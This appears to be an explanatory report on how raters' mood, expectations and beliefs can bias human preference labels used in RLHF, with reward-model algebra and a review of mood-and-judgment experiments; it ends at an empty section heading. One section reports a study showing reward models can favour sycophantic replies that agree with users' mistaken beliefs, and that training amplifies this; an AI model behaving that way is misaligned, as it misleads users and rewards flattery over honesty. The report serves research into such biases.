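# Rater mood and expectations as sources of bias in human preference data

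## What preference labels record and how a rater's state could enter them

Human preference data are records of the choices people make between responses from an AI system. Usually, a person called a *rater* (also an annotator or labeller) reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The record of that choice is a *preference label*. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect tens of thousands of these labels and train their models on them in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

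Developers want a preference label to reflect the two responses being compared, but it can also reflect the rater's bad mood, guess about which model wrote a response, or firm opinion on the topic. This report examines how much these factors influence labels and how they affect a model trained on them.

### From the rater's screen to the trained model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how they collected preference labels for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that came shortly before ChatGPT. They used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors and gave them detailed written instructions. A contractor saw a prompt, most often one a customer had typed into an earlier version of the model, and ranked four to nine responses to it. The team then split each ranking into pairs, which gave six pairs for four responses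 and 36 for nine. Each pair became one label recording which of the two responses the contractor had ranked higher for that prompt.

Raters at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, worked on a different screen. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a chat window in which the rater writes a message, sees two responses and picks the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continues from that response. Raters could also mark how strongly they preferred it, but Anthropic's researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal, so a modest preference and an overwhelming one got the same label.

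The Anthropic team largely let the raters decide what "helpful" meant. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that many other protocols also leave the criteria vague and rely on the reward model to learn them from the raters' choices. Lambert warns in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that the chosen response is only better than the one it was compared with, and that both may be wrong.

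The next step turns choices into numbers. The developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, which takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single score. The scores have no natural unit. Their meaning comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links the gap between two scores to the chance that a rater prefers one response to the other:

P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

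Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and exp is the exponential function. The chance of choosing A depends only on how far A's score lies above B's, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. Equal scores give a 50% chance. If A scores 0.85 higher, exp(−0.85) is about 0.43, so the chance of choosing A is 1/1.43, or about 70%.

Training adjusts the scores until the formula fits the labels as well as it can. Each label adds a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's actual choice. The penalty is 0.36 if that probability was 70% and 1.20 if it was 30%. If raters choose A over B seven times in ten across many similar comparisons, the total penalty is lowest when the gap between their scores is 0.85. The calculation includes only the prompt, the two texts and the choice, with no information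 about the rater's state, so anything else that influenced the choice affects the scores, either as random noise or as a bias towards some kind of text.

Finally, the developer uses the reward model's scores to train the language model. The language model responds to a new prompt, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Ouyang and colleagues did this with 31,000 prompts. The reward model stands in for the raters, so if it slightly favours cheerful replies, that bias affects every cheerful reply it scores.

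Training recipes have grown longer since 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the book to which Lambert's chapter belongs, describes pipelines that combine preference training with training on problems that a program can check, such as mathematics. AI systems now supply some of the preference labels, and the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is not public. Human preferences remain important where no program can check the answer, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give safety training, personalisation and evaluation as examples.

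### Mood, expectation and prior belief

*Rater state* means a rater's temporary condition while labelling, such as mood, strain or tiredness. Suppose a rater who has spent the morning arguing with a landlord compares two replies to a question about a late parcel. One opens with a joke, and the other goes straight to the tracking number. The joke irritates the rater, who picks the plain reply. In a better mood, the same rater might have picked the one with the joke.

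An *expectancy effect* is a change in a judgment caused by what the judge expected to find, when the thing judged stays the same. Suppose two replies give different dates for a treaty. The rater has heard that a new model is in testing, guesses from the tidy formatting that it wrote the reply on the left, and trusts that reply's date without looking it up. When Anthropic's researchers compared several models by how often raters preferred each, the results were closer together than in an earlier experiment. They attributed this mainly to a change in how the models generated text, but they also mentioned a related possibility, that raters' expectations might have changed, since by then the raters were mostly talking to better models.

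*Prior belief* covers what a rater already thinks about the subject or about AI systems. A rater who believes in a herbal remedy prefers the reply that recommends it. A rater who thinks chatbots shouldn't give medical advice prefers whichever reply sends the user to a doctor, no matter how good the other reply is. Neither rater has to be in a particular mood to choose this way, and both would probably make the same choice a month later.

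That persistence makes a belief easy to confuse with a lasting trait. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would change the label. A few hours may be enough for a mood to pass. An expectation about the source no longer affects the label if the developer hides the source, which is called *blinding*. Good evidence might correct a mistaken belief about the remedy. None of these changes would alter the rater's age, education or temperament.

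Researchers have studied lasting differences between raters much more than passing ones. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links people's ratings of AI responses to their demographic details and stated preferences. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), the 1,500 participants came from 75 countries and first filled in a survey on their values, background and familiarity with language models. Such a survey can show whether people with different values rate differently, but not how a participant felt an hour into the task.

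Differences in values need separate treatment because they aren't errors. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" means informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that developers should recruit raters who reflect the diversity of the people they want to serve, and should not try to eliminate disagreement. A correction for mood or expectation therefore shouldn't simply push raters towards agreement, because that would remove some of the effects of mood along with many of the differences in values that the labels are meant to record. Prior beliefs are harder to classify. A taste for blunt answers is a value and a false belief about a drug is a mistake, but many political and religious convictions contain some of each.

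A rater may wince at a cold reply to someone whose father has just died, and the wince is good evidence about the reply. *Incidental mood*, by contrast, has a cause unrelated to the thing being judged. People may not be able to tell which of the two they are feeling. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) draws on psychological work in which people treat their current feeling as information about whatever is in front of them. A feeling can also become incidental within minutes. Distress at a conversation about self-harm may be a proper response to that conversation, but it is incidental if it lingers into the next task, such as a comparison of two holiday plans.

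### Noise, bias and the size of an effect

Suppose one label in ten is a random click. A response that attentive raters prefer 70% of the time then wins 68% of the labels, so the better response still comes out ahead. Random clicks are *noise*, which is error with no consistent direction. *Bias* is error that leans one way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work through a case in which a fifth of the labels come from raters whose condition makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick one kind of response. When two responses are equally good and only one is of that kind, it wins 53% of the labels. They chose these figures to illustrate the arithmetic, not from data.

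Collecting more labels reduces the effect of noise but not of bias. With 100 independent labels, chance alone typically moves the share of labels favoring one response by about five points, which hides a three-point bias. With 10,000 labels, chance moves the share by about half a point, so the bias is easy to see, but it looks the same as a real preference.

Moods can produce random or systematic error. Their effects mostly average out if raters' moods vary independently and don't favour the same kind of response. But if most raters are tired for most of their working hours, and tiredness tends to make them prefer shorter responses, the labels will be biased towards shorter responses. Expectations seem more likely than moods to bias raters in the same direction, since a whole team can hear the same rumour about a model.

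Psychologists often report the size of such influences as a *standardised effect*, *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores. If raters in a good mood give a response 5.2 on average on a seven-point scale, raters in a neutral mood give it 4.9, and the standard deviation is 1.5, then *d* is 0.3 divided by 1.5, or 0.2. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 means that a randomly chosen rater from the good-mood group gives a higher score than one from the neutral group about 56% of the time.

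The measure lets a reader compare a study that used a seven-point scale with one that used a hundred-point scale, but a reader cannot use it to infer an effect on choices from an effect on single ratings. For example, a good mood that adds 0.3 to a rater's opinion of both responses does not change the choice between them.

### What the datasets leave out

A researcher looking for these influences would want to know how raters felt, how long they had been working and what their employers had told them, but public datasets rarely contain this information. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, among the largest recent releases, has 40,476 preference samples. One complete record, for a request for a JavaScript program that scrambles a line of text, contains the type of task, the programming language, the request and the two responses. It also contains three raters' scores of −1, −3 and −2, a short reason for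 each, and an overall score of −2. On this scale, −3 means the first response is much better. The record has no field for the rater's identity, the time of labelling, the hours worked or the rater's mood.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that three to five raters judged each sample. The team kept the three scores that agreed most closely and discarded the sample if those three differed by more than two points. This filtering is a sensible protection against carelessness. It would also remove an outlying label caused by one rater's bad day, but not the effect of anything all the raters shared.

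The same data may show an influence shared among raters. In three of the four subsets, scores cluster around a firm "better" for either response. In the multilingual subset, whose raters came from a different vendor, they cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendor for the other three subsets may have trained its raters, explicitly or unintentionally, to give stronger verdicts, though they allow that easier multilingual prompts could also explain the difference.

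Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that people outside the lab normally never see the instructions raters read before they start; OpenAI published those for InstructGPT but later deleted them. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed the public documents on six model families from five companies. He found that they mostly describe the form of the labelling task well but include little on how the companies select and train raters or how raters' backgrounds might affect the data.

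Wang and colleagues do print their guidelines, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) gives the exact wording its raters saw, including an instruction to avoid the influence of social media trends, news articles and other outside sources. Such an instruction can't do much to limit the effect of a mood the rater hasn't noticed.

Some researchers have begun to collect more data about how raters label. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked raters' mouse movements to reconstruct how they read the responses before choosing. But the data needed to check for effects of mood is mostly missing. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the more widely used datasets lack repeated items and information about time, so nobody can see whether a rater would make the same choice again. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe timestamps as often available, but they agree that workload,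 breaks, time on task and earlier exposure to disturbing material usually go unrecorded.

Almost no study has measured raters' moods and their preference labels together, so there is little direct evidence on whether mood affects the labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present their account as a hypothesis and acknowledge that most public evidence of strain among data workers comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less from people who choose between chatbot replies.

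*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes a system that assigns labelling tasks according to each person's mood and fatigue. To estimate how mood affects accuracy, its designers started from a 12% gain reported in outside research, reasoned that part of it reflected speed, and assumed a 6% gain in accuracy for each point on a ten-point mood scale.

Anyone who wants to estimate the effect of mood on preference labels has to reason from other judgments, such as ratings in psychology laboratories, interviewers' scores, court decisions and survey answers. Expectations are easier to study directly, because an experimenter can show two groups the same response under different names.

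## When a rater's state changes a reward model and when it cancels out

A rater's mood changes a preference label only if it helps one response more than the other. A little algebra shows when that happens.

### Subtracting one response from the other

Suppose a rater's opinion of a response has three parts. The first, q, is its quality, meaning what the rater would think of it in a neutral mood. The second is b × m, where m is the mood (zero when neutral, positive when good) and b is how far mood lifts the rater's opinion of any response at all. The third is c × m × w, where w is the amount of some feature in the response, say warmth, and c is how strongly mood changes the rater's taste for it. For two responses to the same prompt:

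opinion of A = q(A) + b × m + c × m × w(A)

opinion of B = q(B) + b × m + c × m × w(B)

The rater's choice depends on the difference:

opinion of A − opinion of B = q(A) − q(B) + c × m × (w(A) − w(B))

The term b × m cancels out because it is a *common shift*, an influence that moves the rater's opinion of both responses equally. The remaining mood term is a *differential shift*, which favours one kind of response. It is zero if mood doesn't affect the rater's taste for warmth or if the two responses are equally warm.

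Suppose a plain reply has quality 3.5 and no warmth, and a warm reply has quality 3.3 and one unit of warmth. A rater in a neutral mood picks the plain one. If m is 1, b is 0.6 and c is 0.1, the rater's opinion of the plain reply rises to 4.1 and of the warm reply to 4.0, so the label stays the same. If c is 0.3 instead, the rater's opinion of the warm reply rises to 4.2 and the label flips.

*Paired Comparison Methods* (Bramley, 2007), a chapter on how British exam boards compare their standards, traces the idea of a common shift to Louis Thurstone, the psychologist who worked out the theory of paired comparisons in the 1920s. Thurstone saw that a judge would place both objects higher than usual in a generous mood and lower in a mean one. He thought an opposite effect might offset this, because two objects seen side by side can look more different than they are, as a tall person looks taller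 next to a short one. In 1978 David Andrich showed that a judge's general severity cancels out of the comparison anyway, so an examiner who thinks every script is dreadful can still say which of two is better.

A rater's mood cancels out of a comparison only if it stays the same while they read both responses and shifts their opinion of each by the same amount. A phone call between the two responses could break the first condition. Tiredness may break the second, because a tired rater who skims both responses may notice less of the difference in quality, which makes the choice more random.

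Comparing responses side by side also doesn't remove a differential shift, and may enlarge it. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that language models acting as judges were more biased towards long and authoritative-sounding answers when they compared two answers than when they scored each alone. The study didn't test human judges, though Thurstone's contrast effect makes something similar conceivable in people.

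### Thumbs-up and star ratings

A rating of a single response includes all of b × m. Suppose a user clicks thumbs-up whenever their opinion of a reply is above 4. This user would give the plain reply in the example a thumbs-up when in a good mood, but not when in a neutral one.

With many raters in mixed moods, the common shift averages out of these ratings too. It biases a comparison when mood correlates with what the developer is comparing. If users rate the old model in a gloomy week and the new one just before a holiday, the new model looks better than it is. The same can happen with two responses. With c at 0.1, if a gloomy rater (m = −1) scores the plain reply and a cheerful one (m = 1) scores the warm reply, the ratings are 2.9 and 4.0, so the warm reply wins by 1.1 points even though it is worse.

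If a rater's state shifts their view of two responses equally, the shift cancels out when they judge the difference between them, however many points the scale has. The scores in NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3* have several grades, but each score compares two responses, so the shift cancels as it does in a simple choice.

Some of the inflation in single ratings also cancels out during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proved that adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the language model that ideal training produces, even if the amount differs between prompts. So if medical questions depress raters and they mark down every answer by the same amount, the trained model's answers to those questions stay the same.

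An experiment in which each participant rates one item measures the sum of b × m and c × m × w, so its result can't be applied to choices.

### Moods that vary independently

Now suppose mood does make a difference for a pair. The true gap in scores is Δ, and each rater's mood adds a different amount to it. These amounts average zero and have a standard deviation of s, in the reward model's score units.

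Mood shifts that are equal and opposite across raters still have a small effect on the average preference. In the Bradley-Terry model, a score gap of 0.85 between responses A and B gives A a 70% chance of being chosen. If mood adds 1 to the gap for half the raters and subtracts 1 for the other half, their chances of choosing A become 86% and 46%, which average 66%. The average falls because the curve that converts gaps into chances flattens towards the top, so adding 1 raises the chance less than subtracting 1 lowers it. A reward model fitted to these labels learns a gap that is too small.

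The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives, for a different purpose, a convenient approximation for the size of this shortfall. Using it here means assuming that the mood effects follow a bell curve.

1. Replace the logistic curve with the cumulative bell curve, stretched so that the two are equally steep in the middle. The logistic curve has a slope of 1/4 there. The cumulative bell curve of k × x has a slope of k/sqrt(2π), so k must be sqrt(π/8), or about 0.63.
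2. Average the new curve over the mood effects. The result is exactly another cumulative bell curve, with the gap divided by sqrt(1 + k²s²), which is sqrt(1 + πs²/8).
3. Turn the bell curve back into a logistic one.

The learned gap is then approximately

Δ × 1/sqrt(1 + πs²/8)

According to *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025), the third step improves the result in practice, possibly because it restores the logistic curve's thicker tails. Otherwise, the step looks like an unnecessary approximation.

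If s is 0.3, the factor is about 0.98. The reward model learns a gap of 0.84 instead of the true 0.85, and A's predicted share of wins drops by less than half a percentage point. The factor is about 0.85 if s is 1 and 0.62 if s is 2, so independent moods have to be very strong to shrink the gap much.

Mood shrinks the score gap slightly more in pairs of responses that differ a lot in warmth, because it adds more spread to them than to pairs that hardly differ. If every gap shrank by the same factor, the ranking of responses wouldn't change, and the developer could compensate by weakening the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about lasting differences between people. Even if each person follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the mixture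 of their choices generally doesn't, so no single set of scores can reproduce it. The same algebra applies to one person in several moods, although the misfit is tiny at s = 0.3.

### Moods that raters share

If the average mood M, taken as the mean of m over all the labels, isn't zero, the effect of mood doesn't cancel out. The average differential shift is then c × M × (w(A) − w(B)), and a reward model fitted to the labels gives each response a score of roughly q + c × M × w. The model therefore rewards warmth if c × M is positive and penalizes it if c × M is negative. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of this effect more precise but doesn't remove it.

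Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out the same idea in terms of choices. Let p0 be the chance that a rater in an ordinary state prefers A, and let δ ("delta") be the change in that chance when the rater's state has shifted. If a fraction f of the labels come from raters in the shifted state, the overall chance is

(1 − f) × p0 + f × (p0 + δ) = p0 + f × δ

In the case from the previous section, f was 0.2 and δ was 0.15, so two equally good responses split 53 to 47. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, and ln(0.53/0.47) is about 0.12. An even split gives a gap of zero, so the shared state has added 0.12 to the score of the favoured response. Both accounts agree closely here, since a rater who moves from 50% to 65% shifts by 0.62 in score units, and a fifth of that is also about 0.12.

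The two accounts make different predictions for lopsided pairs. A shift of 0.12 in score moves a 50% preference by three points, but a 90% preference by only one. Moving a 90% preference by three points would take a shift of about 0.39. If mood acts on opinions, as in the derivation above, it matters most where the responses are about equally good, and a three-point change in close pairs doesn't imply the same change in lopsided ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk allow δ to differ between kinds of prompt, and their hypothesis, that strained raters reward validation, mainly concerns prompts about distress.

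A developer may not notice the shift even when checking for errors. The usual check measures how well the reward model predicts labels it wasn't trained on. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this check can't reveal the problem if those labels come from the same raters in the same condition. A reward model that had learned the warmth bonus would predict those labels better than one that hadn't.

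Shared conditions also make raters resemble one another, and that causes a separate problem. Raters often work in groups, for one vendor or in one region, and two raters in a group may give more similar labels than two strangers would. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ ("rho"), measures how similar. It is 0 if membership of the group makes no difference and 1 if everyone in it gives the same label. For groups of n raters who each give one label, survey statisticians calculate the *design effect*:

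design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of raters by the design effect gives the number of independent raters who would give the same precision. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk take 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 1,000 raters give about as much precision as 48 independent raters. Chance typically moves the share of labels for one of two equal responses by 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 independent raters and by about seven with 48, which is more than enough to hide a three-point shift.

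Hiring more people at the same five vendors barely helps. If each group doubles to 400, the 2,000 raters are equivalent to 49 independent raters, and the limit is 50 however large the five groups grow. Splitting the original 1,000 raters into ten groups of 100 makes them equivalent to 92, nearly double the original figure. These figures assume an illustrative correlation of 0.1, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

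Correlation between raters' states doesn't change the average shift. Suppose each rater has a one-in-five chance of being in the shifted state. The expected share of shifted labels is a fifth whether raters enter that state one by one or whole vendors enter it together. But correlation lets a particular dataset stray further from that expectation. If five equal vendors shift as blocks, one dataset may contain no shifted raters and the next may contain two vendors' worth, which doubles the three-point shift to six. Because a developer trains on one particular dataset, correlated moods can bias its reward model even if their effect would average zero over many datasets.

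### How training magnifies a shift

A score shift of 0.12 sounds harmless, but the next stage of training can turn it into a much larger difference in what the language model writes. How much larger depends on the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which is a number λ ("lambda") multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The model with the best balance of score and penalty has a simple form. Each response's new probability is its old probability multiplied by exp(score/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. For any two responses, the rescaling cancels:

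new odds of A against B = old odds × exp((r(A) − r(B))/λ)

An extra 0.12 in A's score therefore multiplies its odds by exp(0.12/λ), which is 1.13 if λ is 1 and 3.3 if λ is 0.1. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give a warm reply and a plain one of the same quality. Training on unbiased scores keeps the split even. With the biased scores and λ at 0.1, the warm reply's share rises to 77%, although it won only 53% of the raters' labels. The formula also covers the method Rafailov and colleagues introduced, which trains the language model directly on the labels, without a separate reward model, but has the same optimum.

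Training magnifies real differences in quality in the same way. The 70% preference, a gap of 0.85, becomes odds of about 4,900 to one. If the plain reply is better by that much and the warm reply gets the 0.12 bonus, the gap shrinks to 0.73, and the plain reply is still ahead by nearly 1,500 to one. So the bias stays the same size relative to quality during training. It decides the cases where the scores would otherwise be close, and how much that matters depends on how many such cases there are.

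*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but its central theorem holds for any feature of a response. Under weak training pressure, a feature becomes more common if the starting model's responses with that feature score higher on average than those without it. The size of the change also depends on how common the feature was at the start. In the example with λ at 0.1, warm replies went from 50% to 77%. If only 5% of the starting model's replies had been warm, the same bonus would have raised them to about 15%.

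They also show that the two classes' average scores can differ only because of pairs in which one response has the feature and the other lacks it. This matches the subtraction above, where mood cancelled out whenever w(A) equalled w(B). If a developer's model writes every reply in the same tone, raters' moods will have little effect on what the reward model learns about tone.

They tested the mechanism on public reward models. For each question containing a user's wrong answer or doubt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased agreement on questions where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others. This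 is good evidence that the difference in average scores predicts whether the model will agree with users more or less often, but it doesn't show what caused the difference, and the study didn't examine mood.

All of this describes an ideal optimum that real training only approaches. Stronger optimization pressure also makes the direction harder to predict, because Shapira and colleagues show that a few very high-scoring responses with the feature can reverse the result expected from the averages.

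### When nobody records the influence

The reward model never receives the rater's mood as an input, although the algebra so far has treated mood as known. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the labels but isn't among the reward model's inputs. Their examples include the rater's identity and the day of the week. A passing mood also fits this definition.

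With unlimited labels on every pair of responses, a reward model in this situation recovers the ranking given by the *Borda count*, which is also the name of an old voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other responses. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average opinion, because a label records which response won but not by how much.

Their example is a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A minority would benefit greatly from hearing about it. The information is worth including on average, but most labels favour answers without it, so the reward model learns to score those answers higher.

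When raters differ in mood rather than income, the same property can look like a safeguard. Suppose four raters in five are calm and slightly prefer a brisk reply, while the fifth is upset and strongly dislikes it. In an average of star ratings, the upset rater's strong dislike could outweigh the mild approval of the other four. In comparisons it counts as one vote. This limits how much mood can shift scores in the mixture model. If two responses are equally good and a fifth of raters are in a shifted state, those raters can at most choose the same response every time, which gives it 60% of the labels and a score advantage of about 0.41. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that playing down extreme opinions can be good or bad depending on the case.

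The reward model ranks responses by average opinion if the hidden influence adds a random amount to each response, drawn independently from the same distribution. Mood doesn't meet this condition when it interacts with warmth, because the same mood affects both responses and affects the warmer one more. The ranking may still be right, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

A further theorem shows that no method that sees only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average opinion, even with unlimited data. Fitting a model to numerical ratings does recover average opinions. Ratings preserve how strongly people feel, which comparisons lose, but they also keep the common shift that comparisons remove. If the average mood while labelling isn't neutral, neither method gives the opinion that raters would have had in a neutral mood.

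The ranking can even depend on which responses the developer shows raters. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of rater who disagree about two responses and agree about a third. The first two responses are nearly tied, so raising the third's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% is enough to reverse their learned order. Two developers whose raters had identical moods could therefore end up with different rankings. Shirali and colleagues also estimated how much each political group liked each answer in American opinion surveys, and found that changing the mix of alternatives altered the ranking for 306 of 1,519 questions.

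They also prove that no standard estimation method can use anonymous labels to estimate how much opinions vary between raters. Linking pairs of labels given by the same person makes an estimate possible. That link alone would not isolate the effect of mood, because two labels from one afternoon share both the rater's lasting tastes and that afternoon's mood. Separating the two would take labels from the same person on different days.

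Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a partial way to detect hidden context. Their modified reward model gives each response a range of likely scores instead of a single score, and from these ranges they calculate how much of the variation in scores the responses themselves explain. They tested it on Anthropic's data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The explained share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but it was only 0.53 when they mixed the two without marking which was which. This drop can reveal hidden context only if that context varies, so a mood that every rater shared throughout the labelling would not produce one.

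## Laboratory experiments on mood and judgment

Psychologists have run experiments on mood and judgment since the 1970s, but they have mostly asked people to judge one thing at a time. Their results therefore don't distinguish mood effects that shift all judgments equally from those that shift some more than others.

In a typical experiment, researchers put some people in a good mood and others in a bad one, ask everyone to rate something unrelated, and compare the average ratings. People in the good mood usually give higher ratings, a pattern known as *mood-congruent judgment*. Whether the pattern would also appear when people compare items depends partly on its cause, and psychologists have proposed several.

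### How a mood might get into a judgment

The social psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed that people use their mood as information. People judge something by how they feel about it, in this account, and notice the feeling more readily than its source. Schwarz (2010), in *Feelings-as-Information Theory*, gives the example of Tom, who feels good when he sees Susan and may not realise that the cause is the weather. If the theory is right, Tom should stop using the feeling to judge Susan once he suspects the weather, and should trust it more than usual if he feels good despite something that ought to depress him.

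Alice Isen and Gordon Bower separately developed an older account, in which mood affects judgment through memory. A good mood makes pleasant memories easier to retrieve, so a cheerful rater who reads a reply about Lisbon remembers the dinner by the river and not the stolen wallet. A reminder about the weather shouldn't change the judgment much in this case, because the dinner still comes to mind.

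Joseph Forgas drew on both ideas in his *affect infusion model* of 1995. He argued that mood has little influence when people already know their answer or are pursuing a particular goal, and more when they have to construct a judgment. They may then use their feelings as a shortcut, or they may think at length and draw on memories that fit the mood, so more thought doesn't guarantee less bias. On this account, mood would affect a rater more when choosing between two wedding speeches than when checking which of two replies adds up an invoice correctly.

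Mood may also change how carefully people think. In 1990 Bless, Bohner, Schwarz and Strack gave happy and sad people a message containing either strong or weak arguments. The sad participants thought the arguments through and the happy ones didn't, although the researchers had expected sad participants to pay less attention because they would be busy trying to explain their mood. Schwarz's explanation for the result is that a bad mood suggests something is wrong and so encourages attention to detail, while a good mood suggests that it is safe to rely on general knowledge. Gasper and Spencer (2018), in *Affective Ingredients*, discuss related effects of mood on the use of stereotypes and rules of thumb.

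These accounts have different implications for preference labels. If raters mistake their mood for a reaction to the text, both responses may gain equally. Memories could favour one response if it touches on something the rater remembers well. A change in how carefully raters read is more troublesome, because a cheerful rater may prefer the reply with the confident tone and tidy headings, while a gloomy rater may notice that it gives the wrong date. Mood would then change which reply raters prefer, even if it had no effect on how much they liked the replies on average.

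### The 1983 experiments

Schwarz and Clore tested their idea in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983), which became one of the best-known papers in social psychology. They later described their approach in *Mood as Information* (2003).

The first experiment took place in a small, dark, soundproofed room. The researchers told 61 students that the study was about memory for sounds and played them some short piano phrases. Beforehand, they told some of the students that the room tended to make people tense and depressed, told others that it made people elated, and told the rest nothing about its effect on mood. During a 25-minute wait, each student described a happy or sad event from their own life in vivid detail. The students then rated their satisfaction with life, supposedly to help develop a questionnaire.

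Students who had described a sad event reported less satisfaction with their lives, unless they believed that the room was depressing. In that case, their ratings didn't differ from those of students whose mood the experimenters had left alone. Sad students who thought the room should have elated them gave particularly low ratings. What happy students were told about the room made no difference to their ratings.

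Memory alone can't easily explain this result. The students had just spent many minutes writing about something sad, so sad memories should have been easy to retrieve whatever they believed about the room. Blaming the room seems to have made the feeling irrelevant to their judgments.

For the second experiment, an interviewer who pretended to be calling from out of town telephoned 84 people, either on the first sunny days of spring or several days into a rainy spell. People reported higher satisfaction on the sunny days. But if the interviewer first asked, "By the way, how's the weather down there?", the difference disappeared, as it did if the interviewer described the study as being about weather and mood. Again, the question changed only the answers of people in the gloomier condition. The interviewers themselves didn't suspect that it had any effect. (A similar reminder might help raters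 discount their moods.)

Schwarz and Clore at first thought that the reminders worked only on sad people because most people feel mildly good most of the time, so only a bad mood calls for an explanation. After the 1990 results, Schwarz came to think instead that sad people are more inclined to do the analytical thinking needed to trace a feeling to its source. If so, raters in good moods might be harder to correct than raters in bad moods. But Qiu and Yeung (2008), in *Mood and Comparative Judgment*, cite a 1993 study of product ratings in which attributing a mood to another source reduced the effect of good moods too.

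### Larger replications

The effects in these experiments were very large. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, calculated that the weather had moved life satisfaction by 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of about 1.69, so *d* was about 1. He notes that people who married in the past year and people who have been widowed differ by only about 1.5 points on the same scale.

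Lucas (2018), in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, reports that experiments of this kind have typically found effect sizes between 1 and 2.5. He considers these implausible because the experimenter's procedure has to change mood, and mood then has to change the judgment. If describing a sad event lowers mood by one standard deviation, and each standard deviation drop in mood lowers reported satisfaction by 0.3, the total effect on satisfaction is 0.3. The effect on judgment should therefore be smaller than the effect on mood, yet many of the published effects on judgment were as large or larger.

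Small samples may explain the large effects reported in these studies. A review by Yap and colleagues found that the studies averaged 11 people per group. With two groups of 11, a difference is statistically significant only if *d* is about 0.9 or more. If journals mostly published significant results, the published effects would mostly be large even if the true effect was small.

In 2017, Yap and colleagues published nine replications with samples five to ten times as large as those in the original studies. Most found no significant effect of mood on life satisfaction, and the significant effects were much smaller than the original ones. According to Lucas, the combined estimates were less than a tenth of the original average, with *d* around 0.15. On the scale from the weather experiment, that is a difference of a quarter of a point instead of 1.7 points. At that effect size, a randomly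 chosen person from the happier group would give a higher rating than one from the sadder group about 54% of the time.

Most of the nine studies found no significant effect, but that doesn't mean the effect is zero. If the true effect is 0.15, a study with 100 people per group would detect it less than one time in five, and detecting it four times in five would take about 700 per group. The pooled estimate is more informative than the count of successes and failures, and it suggests a weak effect. Lucas also cites a three-month study by Eid and Diener in which people's moods varied considerably but their life satisfaction stayed fairly steady. The temporary changes in life satisfaction had little to do with mood.

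Schwarz defended the 1983 results to Simonsohn, saying that the weather experiment was about people misreading the source of their mood, not about weather, and that later survey studies, which found almost no link between weather and satisfaction, hadn't measured mood. Simonsohn agrees that the failure of the weather effect doesn't refute the theory. But Yap and colleagues tested the effect of mood itself, so this defence doesn't explain their results.

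A better reason for caution in applying the replications to raters is that life satisfaction may be an unusual judgment. People know a great deal about their own lives, and many have probably considered whether they are satisfied with them. A rater has no such knowledge of two replies that a language model wrote a minute ago. If Forgas is right, mood should affect the rater's judgment more than it affects judgments of life satisfaction. However, Schwarz and Clore chose life satisfaction because they thought people also constructed that judgment on the spot, so the distinction was easier to draw after the replications than before them. For single ratings of AI responses, 0.15 is a reasonable starting point, but the true figure could well be higher.

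### Unfamiliar and ambiguous things

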